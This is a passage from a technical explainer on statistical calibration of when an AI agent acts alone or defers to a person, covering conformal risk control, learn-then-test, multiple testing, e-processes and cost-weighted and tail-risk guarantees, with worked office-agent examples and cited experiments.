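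The system compares the primary model's scores. Suppose it rates four folders for a contract at 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The system shortlists every option within a gap λ of the top score. With λ = 0.4, only the first folder qualifies and the system uses it. With λ = 0.6, the second also qualifies, and the guardian chooses between the two. A larger λ therefore means more asking. (In terms of the threshold rule, s is one minus the difference between the two highest scores, and τ is one minus λ, apart from ties.)

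The loss is the guardian's highest score for any option minus its highest score for an option on the shortlist. If the guardian rates the first folder 0.3 and the second 0.9, the loss is 0.6 when the system acts on the first and 0 when it shortlists both. The loss can be positive even when the system asks, because the shortlist may leave out the option the guardian rates highest. Enlarging the shortlist never raises the loss, so the loss is monotone, and conformal risk control picks the smallest λ that passes the test.

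This guarantee is relative to the guardian. A budget of 0.1 allows the system to do 0.1 worse than the guardian on average, and the guardian's own mistakes don't count toward the budget.

Overman and Bayati first tested the trade-off between cost and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The primary model was GPT-4.1 nano and the guardian was the larger GPT-4.1. They defined the loss so that α is the largest expected drop in accuracy compared with always using the guardian. Each of 30 trials used 400 questions for calibration and 284 for testing:

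| Policy | Accuracy | Sent to guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy compared with random routing at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 55.9% | 0% | $0.032 | – |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.188 | −1.1 points |
| α = 0.20 | 67.2% | 34.3% | $0.234 | +1.9 points |
| α = 0.15 | 71.4% | 44.9% | $0.302 | +2.9 points |
| α = 0.10 | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.407 | +3.1 points |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.521 | +1.6 points |
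| Guardian only | 83.3% | 100% | $0.620 | – |

The drop in accuracy stayed within the budget at every level, and at α = 0.10 it was 6.7 points. The drop is smaller than the loss because the primary model sometimes answers correctly where the guardian would not, and the loss does not subtract those cases. But the system beat random routing by at most 3.1 points. The small model's stated confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, so the guarantee held mainly because the system asked often.

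Two variations did better. Showing the guardian all four answers instead of the shortlist raised accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% at α = 0.25 and cost about 10% more. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini as the primary model and α = 0.025, the system matched the guardian's accuracy while consulting it on 41% of questions and costing 61% as much. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the gains over random routing were smaller, and slightly negative at the tightest and loosest budgets.

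The second trade-off was between helpfulness and safety. Overman and Bayati took 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each with two replies, where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness while ignoring safety, and the guardian always picked the reply that human annotators had labelled less severe. The loss was excess severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Without the guardian, the system chose the more helpful reply 51.9% of the time, with an average loss of 0.676. At α = 0.30, it chose the more helpful reply 32.5% of the time, and the average loss fell to 0.245. The guardian decided 71.7% of cases at α = 0.30 and 91.8% at α = 0.10.

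Average loss was below the budget at all six levels tested, but individual runs varied. At α = 0.40, the mean was 0.379 with a standard deviation of 0.064, so a run one standard deviation above the mean would exceed the budget. The paper's calibration formula sets B = 1, but a severity scale that goes up to 3 needs B = 3. With 500 calibration cases, this raises the added term only from 0.002 to 0.006.

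Overman and Bayati also claim that the calibrated gap is nearly optimal among rules that use only the primary model's score gap, with a shortfall in usefulness of order 1/n. Their proof applies the lower bound α − 2B/(n + 1) to each calibration set separately, but that bound holds only on average over calibration sets. The calibrated gap varies from one set to another by an amount of order 1/√n. If usefulness drops sharply just past the ideal gap, the average shortfall can also be of order 1/√n, so the claim requires usefulness to change more smoothly with the gap than the theorem assumes.

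### When the next loss cannot reach B

The algorithm allows for an unseen loss as large as B at every threshold, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the office agent pays invoices of up to τ dollars alone and asks about larger ones, so the score is the invoice amount. The largest possible invoice is $10,000, there are 999 past invoices, and the budget is an expected loss of $5 per invoice. The total allowance for the past invoices and the new one is $5,000. Since the test adds B = $10,000 to the past losses, it fails at every limit and the agent must always ask.

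But with a limit of $1,000, the next loss cannot exceed $1,000. If the wrong invoices of up to $1,000 in the calibration set add up to $3,500, adding $1,000 for the next loss gives $4,500, and the limit passes. Yeh and colleagues introduced this refinement, which replaces B with a bound U(τ) that depends on the threshold. The proof is unchanged, because step 1 needs only an upper bound on the new loss at each τ.

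Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, start from this version and find further unused budget. They take a complete group of n + 1 cases, hold out each case in turn, run the rule on the others and add up the held-out losses. A rule that ignores the order of its cases is valid for all exchangeable data exactly when this total is at most (n + 1)α for every possible group. The unused budget comes from the many groups whose total is below that limit.

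Their method, recertification, divides the leftover equally among the n + 1 cases. For each possible new case, it works out how much the loss could rise without exceeding that case's share, then picks the most permissive setting that respects all these limits. The increases in any group add up to no more than its leftover, so the new rule is also valid, and the operator can repeat the process. (The "e" in e-closure refers to e-values, non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1 under a hypothesis. Here a held-out loss divided by α is an e-value, and an expected value below 1 means that some budget is left.)

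A small example from the paper translates easily to an agent. Suppose a setting a between 0 and 1 determines how much of a job the agent completes before a person checks it. A mistake costs a on an expensive job and a/2 on a cheap one. With two calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.5, the methods allow these values of a:

| Calibration cases | Using B | Using U | After one round | After many rounds |
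|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two expensive | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.617 | 0.625 |
| Two cheap | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

If the new job in the last row is expensive, holding it out leaves two cheap cases, which allow a = 0.75, so its loss is 0.75. Holding out either cheap job leaves one of each, which allows a = 0.60, so the loss is 0.30 each time. The total is 1.35, compared with an allowance of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Each case gets a third of the remaining 0.15, so the loss on the expensive job can rise by 0.05 and a can rise to 0.80. A cheap new job would allow a larger a, so the expensive one sets the limit.

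Bai and Ramdas tested the methods on image classification with only 50 calibration cases, where a system could name one class, a group of five or all 100. When every image received the same level of detail, the possible loss was small at cautious settings, and most of the improvement came from using U. With a 2% risk target, using B gave a risk of 0.04% and answers averaging 99.5 classes, which are almost useless. Using U gave a risk of 1.96% and an average of 78.0 classes.

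When the level of detail depended on the classifier's confidence, U equaled B at every useful setting and didn't help. Recertification still helped. At a target of 15%, 500 rounds reduced the average answer from 10.77 classes to 8.92 and raised the risk from 14.21% to 14.95%.

An agent whose actions are either harmful or harmless is closer to the second case, since a single executed mistake incurs a loss of B. In the example with 999 actions, the held-out losses add up to exactly ten, so there is no slack for recertification to use. Recertification is more useful when losses vary in size or calibration cases are few. It also requires checking every combination of score and loss that the next action could have, which is easy with a few types of action but computationally demanding with continuous scores.

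For any calibration set, the recertified rule is at least as permissive as the original, so its true risk is at least as high. Using up the leftover budget can therefore raise, but not lower, the share of calibration sets that produce a threshold with true risk above α.

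## Learn then test: a bound that holds with stated confidence

Suppose a software company installs the office agent at 500 firms and uses conformal risk control to calibrate it separately at each, with 999 past actions and a 1% budget as before. About 230 of the firms get a threshold whose true risk is above 1%. The company may not mind, since its losses average out across firms, but the owner of one firm needs an assurance about that firm's threshold.

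Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that gives the owner this assurance. If R(τ) is the true risk at threshold τ, the method chooses a threshold τ̂ for which

P(R(τ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the calibration sets the owner might have collected. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of these sets lead to a threshold that lets the agent exceed the budget. If the owner collected one of them, the agent exceeds the budget for as long as that threshold is in use.

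Bates and colleagues offered the same kind of guarantee in 2021 with risk-controlling prediction sets. Their method computes an upper confidence bound at each threshold, a number that is at least as high as the true risk with probability 1 − δ, and raises the threshold until just before the bound passes α. It needs the risk to be monotone, so that the true risk crosses α at a single point and the method fails only if the bound is too low there. Learn then test works even when the risk isn't monotone.

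### The procedure

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate thresholds τ₁, …, τ_N.
2. For each candidate, set up the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that R(τⱼ) > α.
3. Compute a p-value pⱼ for each null hypothesis. A small p-value means that an unsafe threshold would rarely produce losses as low as those in the calibration set. Formally, if τⱼ is unsafe, pⱼ must fall at or below any number u with probability at most u.
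4. Pass or fail each candidate with a rule that limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of passing even one unsafe threshold, to δ.
5. Use any threshold that passed. If none did, always ask.

The guarantee follows from step 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passed is safe, so the operator can choose any of them. The operator can even reuse the calibration data to choose, for instance by finding the threshold that would have saved the bookkeeper the most time.

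Each candidate can be a combination of a threshold, a prompt and a model, not just a threshold on a single score, because the test uses only the losses that each candidate produces. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) uses the method to decide when a language model can stop reasoning about a problem. Its tests cover the whole running system, including a component that keeps learning while the model works.

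Learn then test assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the distribution the agent will face, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Actions within a task are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil them all. An operator with 300 actions from 20 long tasks should therefore treat each task as one case.

### A p-value for each threshold

When every action is either harmful or harmless, the operator can use the exact binomial p-value. If the agent would have executed k harmful actions among the n calibration cases, this is

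p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of k or fewer harmful outcomes in n independent trials that each go wrong with probability α. In the office example, with n = 999 and α = 1%, four harmful actions give p = 0.029 and five give p = 0.067. At δ = 0.05, a single threshold passes with four but not with five. Conformal risk control allowed nine.

Losses of varying size need a different formula. After dividing every loss by B, so that losses lie between 0 and 1, let R̂ be their average at the threshold being tested. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, give a short proof that

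p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

is a valid p-value when R̂ is below α (otherwise p = 1). This is the Hoeffding p-value. It is weak for rare harms because it allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. A loss that equals 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of only about 0.01.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use for losses of varying size, is the smaller of two quantities:

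exp(−n·h(R̂, α)) and e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉),

where h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), e is about 2.718, and R̂ is replaced by α in the first quantity if it is larger. The first is a sharper version of Hoeffding's bound. The second is the binomial probability with an extra factor of e, which makes it valid for losses between 0 and 1. In the office example, four harmful actions give p = 0.078 and three give p = 0.028, so using this formula instead of the exact binomial one costs one harmful action.

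### Testing many thresholds

If an operator tests each candidate at level δ, the chance of passing an unsafe one grows with the number of candidates. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of 50 independent tests at a level of 1%. If all 50 null hypotheses are true, the probability of at least one false pass is 39.5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which passes a candidate only if pⱼ ≤ δ/N. Each unsafe candidate then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. This bound holds for any dependence between the tests, which matters because they all use the same calibration cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to language models, with binomial tests on 20 thresholds.

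Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The operator orders the candidate thresholds, usually from most to least cautious, and tests each at the full level δ until one fails. Only the candidates before the failure pass. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

The proof requires the operator to choose the testing order without using the calibration data. Suppose an operator tests 20 candidate prompts, each on its own independent data, and every prompt has a true risk exactly at the threshold for being unsafe. At δ = 0.05, there is about a 64% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. If the operator sorts the prompts by p-value and starts with the smallest, the test passes an unsafe prompt in about 64% of cases instead of 5%, because the data now determine which unsafe prompt is tested first.

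With one threshold, the operator can order the candidate values in advance, from more asking to less. When the candidates have no natural order, the operator can learn one from separate data. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, split the calibration set in two. They use one part to discard candidates that are worse than another in every respect and to rank the rest, and the other part to run the tests. This split leaves fewer cases for testing.

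Fixed sequence testing also stops at its first failure, even if better candidates come later. Graphical testing is more flexible. It gives each candidate a share of δ and uses arrows to show where that share goes if the candidate passes. Suppose the office could use either of two scores, the model's confidence or the agreement among several sampled answers. It could give 0.025 to the most cautious threshold on each score, with arrows leading to the next threshold on the same score. If every threshold on one score passes, its 0.025 moves to the other score, where testing continues at 0.05. If testing on one score fails early, the other still has its own 0.025. Fixed sequence testing is the special case with a single chain whose first candidate starts with all of δ.

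Graphical testing can use almost all of the allowed error probability δ. In an image-classification test with two risks and δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the settings it chose exceeded a risk limit in 10% of random data splits.

### How many cases a 1% budget needs

The evidence for a threshold is strongest when the agent would have done no harm in any of the n cases. With the binomial p-value, the threshold then passes if 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 299. The Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value also equals 0.99ⁿ when there is no harm, so it requires the same number of cases. The plain Hoeffding p-value requires exp(−2n × 0.01²) ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ 14,979.

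The table compares the methods at δ = 0.05, along with the number of harmful actions that each allows in the office's 999 cases:

| Method | Cases needed with no harm | Harmful actions allowed in 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (weaker guarantee) | 99 | 9 |
| Binomial, fixed sequence | 299 | 4 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus, fixed sequence | 299 | 3 |
| Binomial, Bonferroni over 20 thresholds | 597 | 1 |
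| Hoeffding, fixed sequence | 14,979 | Cannot pass |

The choice of p-value matters far more here than the correction for testing many thresholds. Using the Hoeffding p-value instead of the binomial one multiplies the minimum number of cases by 50, while a Bonferroni correction over 20 thresholds only doubles it. That minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so the binomial test with Bonferroni needs only 986 cases even for 1,001 thresholds.

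These counts include actions that the agent would have asked about, since the budget is for harm per proposed action. If the budget limits the error rate among executed actions, only those actions count as evidence. *ThinkJev* (2026) gives an example in which a fast procedure makes some decisions and passes on the rest. The paper counts each group of related decisions as one case, so a 1% target requires about 300 accepted groups without an error.

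The start of a fixed sequence is then difficult, because the strictest threshold accepts the fewest cases. If even the most confident answers include mistakes, testing stops before the system can answer anything alone. In *ThinkJev*, the tests accepted no decisions from Qwen3.5-9B at three of the four targets. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B and a 5% target, the fast procedure answered 24.5% of decisions, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong.

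The measured error rate was above the target in one case, Qwen3.8-27B with a target of 10%, where it was 10.5% (confidence interval 9.5% to 11.7%). The paper counts this as a violation, but the true risk may still have been within the target, and the guarantee allows a proportion δ of calibration sets to fail.

### A loss that can fall as the threshold rises

Angelopoulos and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a loss that is not monotone. Their model gave each of 80 kinds of object a probability of appearing in a photograph from MS COCO, a standard image collection. They listed every kind whose probability was at or above a cut-off. The loss was the share of listed kinds that were not in the photograph, and its expected value is the false discovery rate.

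A stricter cut-off can make this loss worse. Suppose the model gives a dog a probability of 0.9, a cup 0.8 and a chair 0.7, and only the cup is absent. A cut-off of 0.65 lists all three, so a third of the list is wrong. A cut-off of 0.75 removes the chair, and half of the list is wrong. A cut-off of 0.85 leaves only the dog, and nothing is wrong. The proof for conformal risk control breaks down here because it needs caution never to increase the loss. (The error rate among an agent's executed actions can move in the same way.)

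The experiment used 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for checking, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The budget was α = 0.2, δ was 0.1, and the candidates were 1,001 evenly spaced cut-offs from 0 to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared Bonferroni, fixed sequence testing from one or several starting points, and a uniform bound that must hold at every cut-off at once. The uniform bound was much too cautious, and across their experiments fixed sequence testing was much more powerful than Bonferroni.

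With so much data, however, the choice of correction had little effect on the length of the typical list. At a looser budget of 50%, the median list had six objects with fixed sequence testing and five with either Bonferroni or the uniform bound.

### Stopping early with e-processes

An operator who pays a bookkeeper to judge past actions would like to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if the operator checks an ordinary p-value after every case and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, the chance of approving an unsafe threshold rises above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result.

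Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, replace p-values with e-processes, which remain valid at whatever moment the operator stops. One way to understand an e-process is as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the threshold is safe. The gambler starts with 1, and after each case with loss L (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), the wealth is multiplied by

1 + μ(α − L),

where μ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 − α). The gambler may change μ from case to case but must choose it before seeing the next loss.

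If the threshold is unsafe, the expected value of L is above α, so each bet loses money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the operator can stop and pass the threshold once the wealth reaches 20. (With several thresholds, the operator still needs Bonferroni or a fixed sequence.)

With a 1% budget and a bet of μ = 0.5, each harmless case multiplies the wealth by 1.005, so the threshold passes after 601 harmless cases. Each harmful case multiplies the wealth by 0.505, which takes another 137 harmless cases to make up. With a bet close to the largest allowed, the threshold passes after 299 harmless cases, as in the binomial test, but one harmful case destroys nearly all the wealth.

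Zecchin and colleagues also use the accumulated wealth to decide which candidate to test next. They first tried this on 20 control policies for a simulated running robot, where each test ran one policy once. As the choice of the next policy relied more on earlier results, the share of the reliable policies that the procedure identified rose from 32% to 85%.

In their other experiment, they searched for prompts with which a small language model, Llama 3 8B, would make mistakes in at most 20% of cases. After 1,000 tests, the adaptive procedure had found 50% of the reliable prompts, while one that chose prompts at random had found fewer than 10%.

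These savings don't carry over fully to a threshold for asking. Each robot run gives information about one policy, but once a bookkeeper has judged an action, its loss is known at every threshold. Choosing what to test next therefore saves little, and most of the benefit must come from stopping early. An operator comparing several prompts or models, each of which needs its own runs, could save much more.

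Betting can also help when all the data have already been collected. Kotte compared three bounds across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with error targets of 20% or less. Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 combinations, the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, in 72, and a betting test in 80. Better bounds could not certify a threshold in most of the remaining combinations, because many of the models had error rates far above the targets.

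### Choosing between the guarantees

In the 500-firm example, switching from conformal risk control to the binomial test with a fixed sequence and a fine grid reduces the number of firms above the 1% budget from about 230 to about 14. The average true risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, which leaves half the budget as a margin against unlucky calibration sets.

The stronger guarantee makes the agent ask more often, but only slightly more if the score is good at identifying harmful actions. Suppose again that 30 of a firm's 999 past actions were harmful. If the score is no better than chance, the agent acts alone on 16% of its proposals under learn then test, compared with 32% under conformal risk control. If all 30 harmful actions are among the 100 with the highest scores, the figures are 92% and 93%.

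The margin also shrinks when the budget allows more harmful cases. At α = 10%, the binomial test allows about 84 harmful actions in 999, while conformal risk control allows 99.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that raise an alarm when a language model's output looks wrong or harmful. An alarm could stop the model or call in a person, and the risk to be limited was the share of sound outputs that triggered an alarm. On mathematics problems, both kinds of calibration kept false alarms within the set limit. The monitor calibrated for expected risk caught more wrong solutions than the one calibrated with a high-probability bound, as one would expect from its less cautious threshold.

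Neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. A high-probability guarantee doesn't limit the risk for unlucky calibration sets, so with α = 1%, δ = 5% and B = 1, it only ensures that the expected risk is below 6%. Keeping the average risk to at most 0.05% does ensure that no more than 5% of calibration sets lead to a risk above 1%. But conformal risk control needs at least 1,999 cases to guarantee that average, whereas learn then test gives the same assurance about the 1% limit with 299.

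A guarantee on expected loss suits an operator who calibrates many times, such as the software company with 500 firms or an office that recalibrates every month with fresh cases. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and these operators use many such sets. With a 1% budget and δ = 0.05, it is also the only one of the two guarantees available to an operator with between 99 and 298 cases.

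Learn then test is the better choice when a threshold will stay in place for a long time or when the harm from exceeding the budget would be hard to repair. Schirmer and colleagues recommend a high-probability bound when a single violation is serious and there is enough calibration data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* suggests that learn then test may be preferable for a fixed deployment because it certifies the policy that the operator will run. An insurer or auditor approving one particular agent would have the same reason to ask for it.

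## Weighting errors by the size of their consequences

A guarantee that counts mistakes treats a failed search like a lost payment, whether it limits an average or holds with 95% confidence. But both methods accept any bounded loss, so the operator can put the size of the harm into the loss itself. For a proposed action with score s, the consequence-weighted loss at threshold τ is

L(τ) = c · 1{wrong} · 1{s ≤ τ},

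where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The loss is c when the agent executes a wrong action, and zero in every other case (again assuming that the person decides correctly when asked).

This loss is monotone because raising τ can only change the last factor from 0 to 1. Conformal risk control therefore keeps the expected harm per proposed action at or below α. Both α and the largest possible consequence, B, can be in dollars. Learn then test gives a version of this guarantee that holds with high probability, once the operator divides every loss by B.

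The c in the loss is the actual cost of the mistake, which the bookkeeper can record afterwards. The score is computed before the action, so it can only use an estimate of c. If the estimate differs from the recorded cost, the guarantee still holds for the recorded costs, but the agent may ask about the wrong actions.

### The loss sets the guarantee and the score selects the actions

If the score is an estimated error probability, τ sets the same cut-off on that probability for every action. A heavier loss lowers the cut-off for both payments and searches, so weighting the loss alone does not make the agent more careful with payments than with searches.

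Suppose that 90% of an agent's proposals are searches, where a mistake costs $1, and 10% are payments, where it costs $10,000. In both groups, the error probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and the software knows it exactly. With unlimited calibration data, the four combinations of loss and score give these results:

| What the budget limits | Score | Searches executed | Payments executed | Expected harm per proposal |
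|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, at most 4.6% of proposals | p | 95.9% | 95.9% | $46.04 |
| Errors, at most 4.6% of proposals | p·c | 100% | 44.7% | $10.05 |
| Harm, at most $5 per proposal | p | 31.6% | 31.6% | $5.00 |
| Harm, at most $5 per proposal | p·c | 100% | 31.5% | $5.00 |

In the last two rows, the guarantee is the same and the agent executes almost the same share of payments. But in the third row, the agent also asks about 68% of searches, because the 3.2% cut-off that makes payments safe enough applies to searches too. Including c in the score removes those questions and raises the share of all proposals that the agent executes from 32% to 93%. Separate thresholds for searches and payments would have the same effect. Ranking by p·c is the best possible choice here, for the reason given with Chow's rule.

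The second row shows the opposite mistake of weighting the score but leaving the loss as a count of errors. The agent then executes low-stakes actions first, but nothing limits the harm. With an error budget of 4.5%, it executes every search and no payments, and the expected harm is about 5 cents per proposal. Raising the budget to 5% lets it execute everything, which increases the expected harm to about $50 per proposal.

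Weighting errors while training a model has a similar limitation. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained classifiers to predict failures in 2,000 simulated robot journeys. A near-miss counted five times as much as straying from the path. For logistic regression, this weighting raised the share of near-misses detected from 85.1% to 98.5%, but false alarms rose from 14.3% to 33.3%. An adaptive version, which also accounted for speed, distance to obstacles and sensor noise, detected 99.8% with 49.9% false alarms.

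When Ferzana compared the methods at the same false-alarm rate, the advantage shrank to 0.2 percentage points (98.6% against 98.4%). Most of the gain had come from raising more alarms, which an operator can also do by moving a threshold. The weights did little to help the model distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones.

### The largest consequence determines how much data the operator needs

Conformal risk control counts one unseen loss of the maximum size, B, in addition to the losses in the n past cases. If those cases contain no losses, the average must still satisfy B/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the budget per action, so n must be at least B/α − 1. With a maximum loss of $10,000 and a budget of $5 per action, that is 1,999 cases. With fewer cases, the agent must always ask, even if it made no mistakes in any of them.

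Learn then test needs about three times as many. With the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, 95% confidence and a fixed testing sequence, the minimum numbers of loss-free cases for a $5 budget are:

| Largest possible consequence | Conformal risk control | Learn then test |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 199 | 598 |
| $10,000 | 1,999 | 5,990 |
| $100,000 | 19,999 | 59,914 |

At 1,000 proposals a month, collecting enough records for the middle row takes two months for the weaker guarantee and six for the stronger one. For the last row it takes 20 months and five years, respectively, which is long enough for a change of suppliers or software to break exchangeability.

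The minimum depends on the largest possible consequence, however rare it is. A single $100,000 contract among thousands of small invoices moves the whole calibration to the last row. Scaling consequences to between 0 and 1 doesn't change the minimum, because the $5 budget shrinks by the same factor, to 0.0005 or 0.00005.

An operator can reduce B by forbidding the agent to act alone on anything above a fixed amount. If every payment over $1,000 goes to the bookkeeper, no executed action can lose more than $1,000, and 199 loss-free cases are enough. Recording every larger loss as $1,000 also lowers B to $1,000, but the guarantee then covers only the first $1,000 of each loss.

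The refinement by Yeh and colleagues replaces B with the largest loss possible at each threshold. This works well when the score is the invoice amount, but it does not necessarily help when the score is p·c. A $10,000 payment with an estimated error probability near zero has a score near zero, so it passes almost any threshold, and the largest possible loss stays at $10,000.

Setting a minimum for the estimate of p solves this. Suppose the software never uses an estimate below 1%. At a threshold of $10, the agent then has to ask before any action whose consequence is above $1,000, since 1% of a larger amount would exceed $10. The operator can therefore add $1,000 to the past losses instead of $10,000, provided that the recorded cost of a mistake never exceeds the c in the score. The drawback is that the agent has to ask about payments over $1,000 even when it is almost certain about them.

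### A cost-weighted budget that did not bind

A budget expressed as a fraction of the worst possible harm can look strict but have no effect. Rafe and Das (2026) found this in *CHOIR* when they applied a cost-weighted bound to 4.04 million car crashes in Texas. Their system predicts a driver's injury as a range of levels on a five-level police scale, which runs from no injury to death.

The loss is zero if the range contains the recorded injury level. Otherwise, it is the cost of that injury on a US government scale, divided by the cost of a death. A missed level corresponds to a wrong action that an agent executes. The system widens the ranges until the average loss on the calibration crashes, with the usual allowance for one unseen case, is within the budget.

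Rafe and Das first tried budgets between 1% and 10%. Most crashes injure nobody, so even ranges that missed every injury would have had an average loss of only about 0.5% of the cost of a death. Such ranges would have met every budget, so the calibration produced the narrowest ranges possible.

The same happened with a simpler loss that equals 1 when the range misses a death and 0 otherwise. Deaths made up 0.31% of the 810,082 test records. At the initial budgets, the ranges missed 1,544 of the 2,475 deaths, or 62.4%. The guarantee still held because those 1,544 records were only 0.19% of all test records.

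With a budget of 0.05%, the constraint took effect and the share of deaths missed fell to 16.2%. This is close to what the arithmetic allows, because a limit on missed deaths per record becomes a limit per death when divided by the share of records that are deaths, and 0.05% divided by 0.31% is about 16%. Missing at most 1% of deaths would require a budget of about 0.003%, and so about 33,000 calibration cases even if the ranges missed no deaths among them. (The study had 808,594.)

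On a single test set, the measured loss exceeded the budget at several of the smallest settings, by at most 4.8% of the budget. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds only on average. Over 100 random splits, the average rate of missed deaths exceeded its budget by at most 0.5% of that budget, which is within the simulation's error.

The office agent has the same problem. If it never asks in the month with 900 searches and 100 payments, the expected harm is about $50 per action, or 0.5% of the $10,000 maximum. A budget of 1% of the maximum would therefore let the agent pay every invoice without asking. An operator should work out the expected harm of never asking before choosing α.

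### Many small losses and one large one

An expected-harm budget limits the total loss, whether it comes from one large error or many small ones. Suppose the office has 3,999 past cases and a budget of $5 per action. Including the unseen case, the total allowance is $20,000, and the test reserves $10,000 of it for that case. The remaining $10,000 could cover one lost payment or 500 misfiled contracts that cost $20 each to sort out.

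An operator who can absorb either loss has no reason to distinguish them. But a small company might cope with the misfiled contracts and be unable to pay salaries after the lost payment, so it needs a measure that depends on how bad the worst cases are.

One candidate is a high quantile of the loss, which finance calls value at risk. The 99% quantile is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below in at least 99% of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that conformal risk control can limit this quantile directly if the loss is redefined as 1 when the harm exceeds a chosen amount and 0 otherwise. The office then needs only 99 past cases to keep the chance of losing more than $1,000 on the next action at or below 1%, and the maximum consequence no longer matters.

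But a quantile says nothing about the size of the losses beyond it. The usual remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share 1 − β of cases. Its standard formula is

CVaR_β(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The best t is the β-quantile, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. The following two patterns of harm have the same expected loss:

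| Pattern of harm | Expected loss | 99% quantile | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action in 2,000 loses $10,000 | $5 | $0 | $500 |
| One action in four loses $20 | $5 | $20 | $20 |

The quantile ranks the catastrophic pattern as safer because a loss that happens once in 2,000 actions lies beyond it, whereas CVaR ranks that pattern as riskier.

### Guarantees for the worst cases

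Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether an expected-loss guarantee like theirs could cover CVaR. Yeh and colleagues showed that it can. They fix a value of t without looking at the calibration data and replace each loss L with

t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − β).

The new loss is still monotone, so ordinary conformal risk control can limit its expected value. CVaR is the formula's smallest value over all t, so the value at any fixed t is an upper bound on CVaR.

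A limit on CVaR adds less than it seems to when the agent rarely does harm. If fewer than 1% of proposals lead to any loss, the 99% quantile is zero and so is the best t. CVaR, the average loss over the worst 1% of proposals, is then 100 times the expected loss. A $500 limit on CVaR is therefore the same rule as a $5 limit on expected harm, and it needs the same 1,999 cases.

The operator needs a tighter limit to permit the $20 pattern in the table and exclude the $10,000 one. With a CVaR limit of $40 and t = $20, the test requires at least 49,899 past cases, none with a loss above $20. That is 25 times as many cases as the limit on expected harm requires.

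An experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that the overlap with expected loss can matter in practice. They limited the tail losses of a system that trades electricity with a battery, at β = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Average CVaR stayed within every limit. But at β = 0.90 and 0.95, the best t was at or very near zero, so the method was close to limiting the average of the losing days. Fine-tuning the price forecasts to account for the limit also improved the trading objective by 7.2% to 22.6% on average compared with adding the limit afterwards.

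Other methods offer a high-probability guarantee. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses the sorted calibration losses to construct a curve that, with probability 1 − δ, lies on or above every quantile of the true loss distribution. The same curve gives a bound on CVaR or any other weighted average of quantiles. Because it must bound every quantile at once, the curve is often far too cautious in the part of the distribution the operator cares about.

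*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chosen tail measure directly from the sorted losses and adds a margin based on the normal distribution. The method was tested on toxic replies from Llama 2 7B to 10,000 prompts, with a second classifier standing in for the human raters. The system released a reply only if an automatic toxicity score was below the threshold, and otherwise sampled another one or declined to answer. The method kept CVaR within its limits and needed fewer samples per released reply than the cautious bounds. Calibration used 6,000 of the prompts, and the normal approximation is guaranteed only as the number of cases grows without limit.

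With less data, the approximation can fail. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, compared the methods on three tasks with 200 calibration cases, 500 test cases and 1,000 repetitions. The goal was to keep the average of the worst 20% of losses at or below 0.4 with 90% confidence:

| Method | Repetitions within the limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
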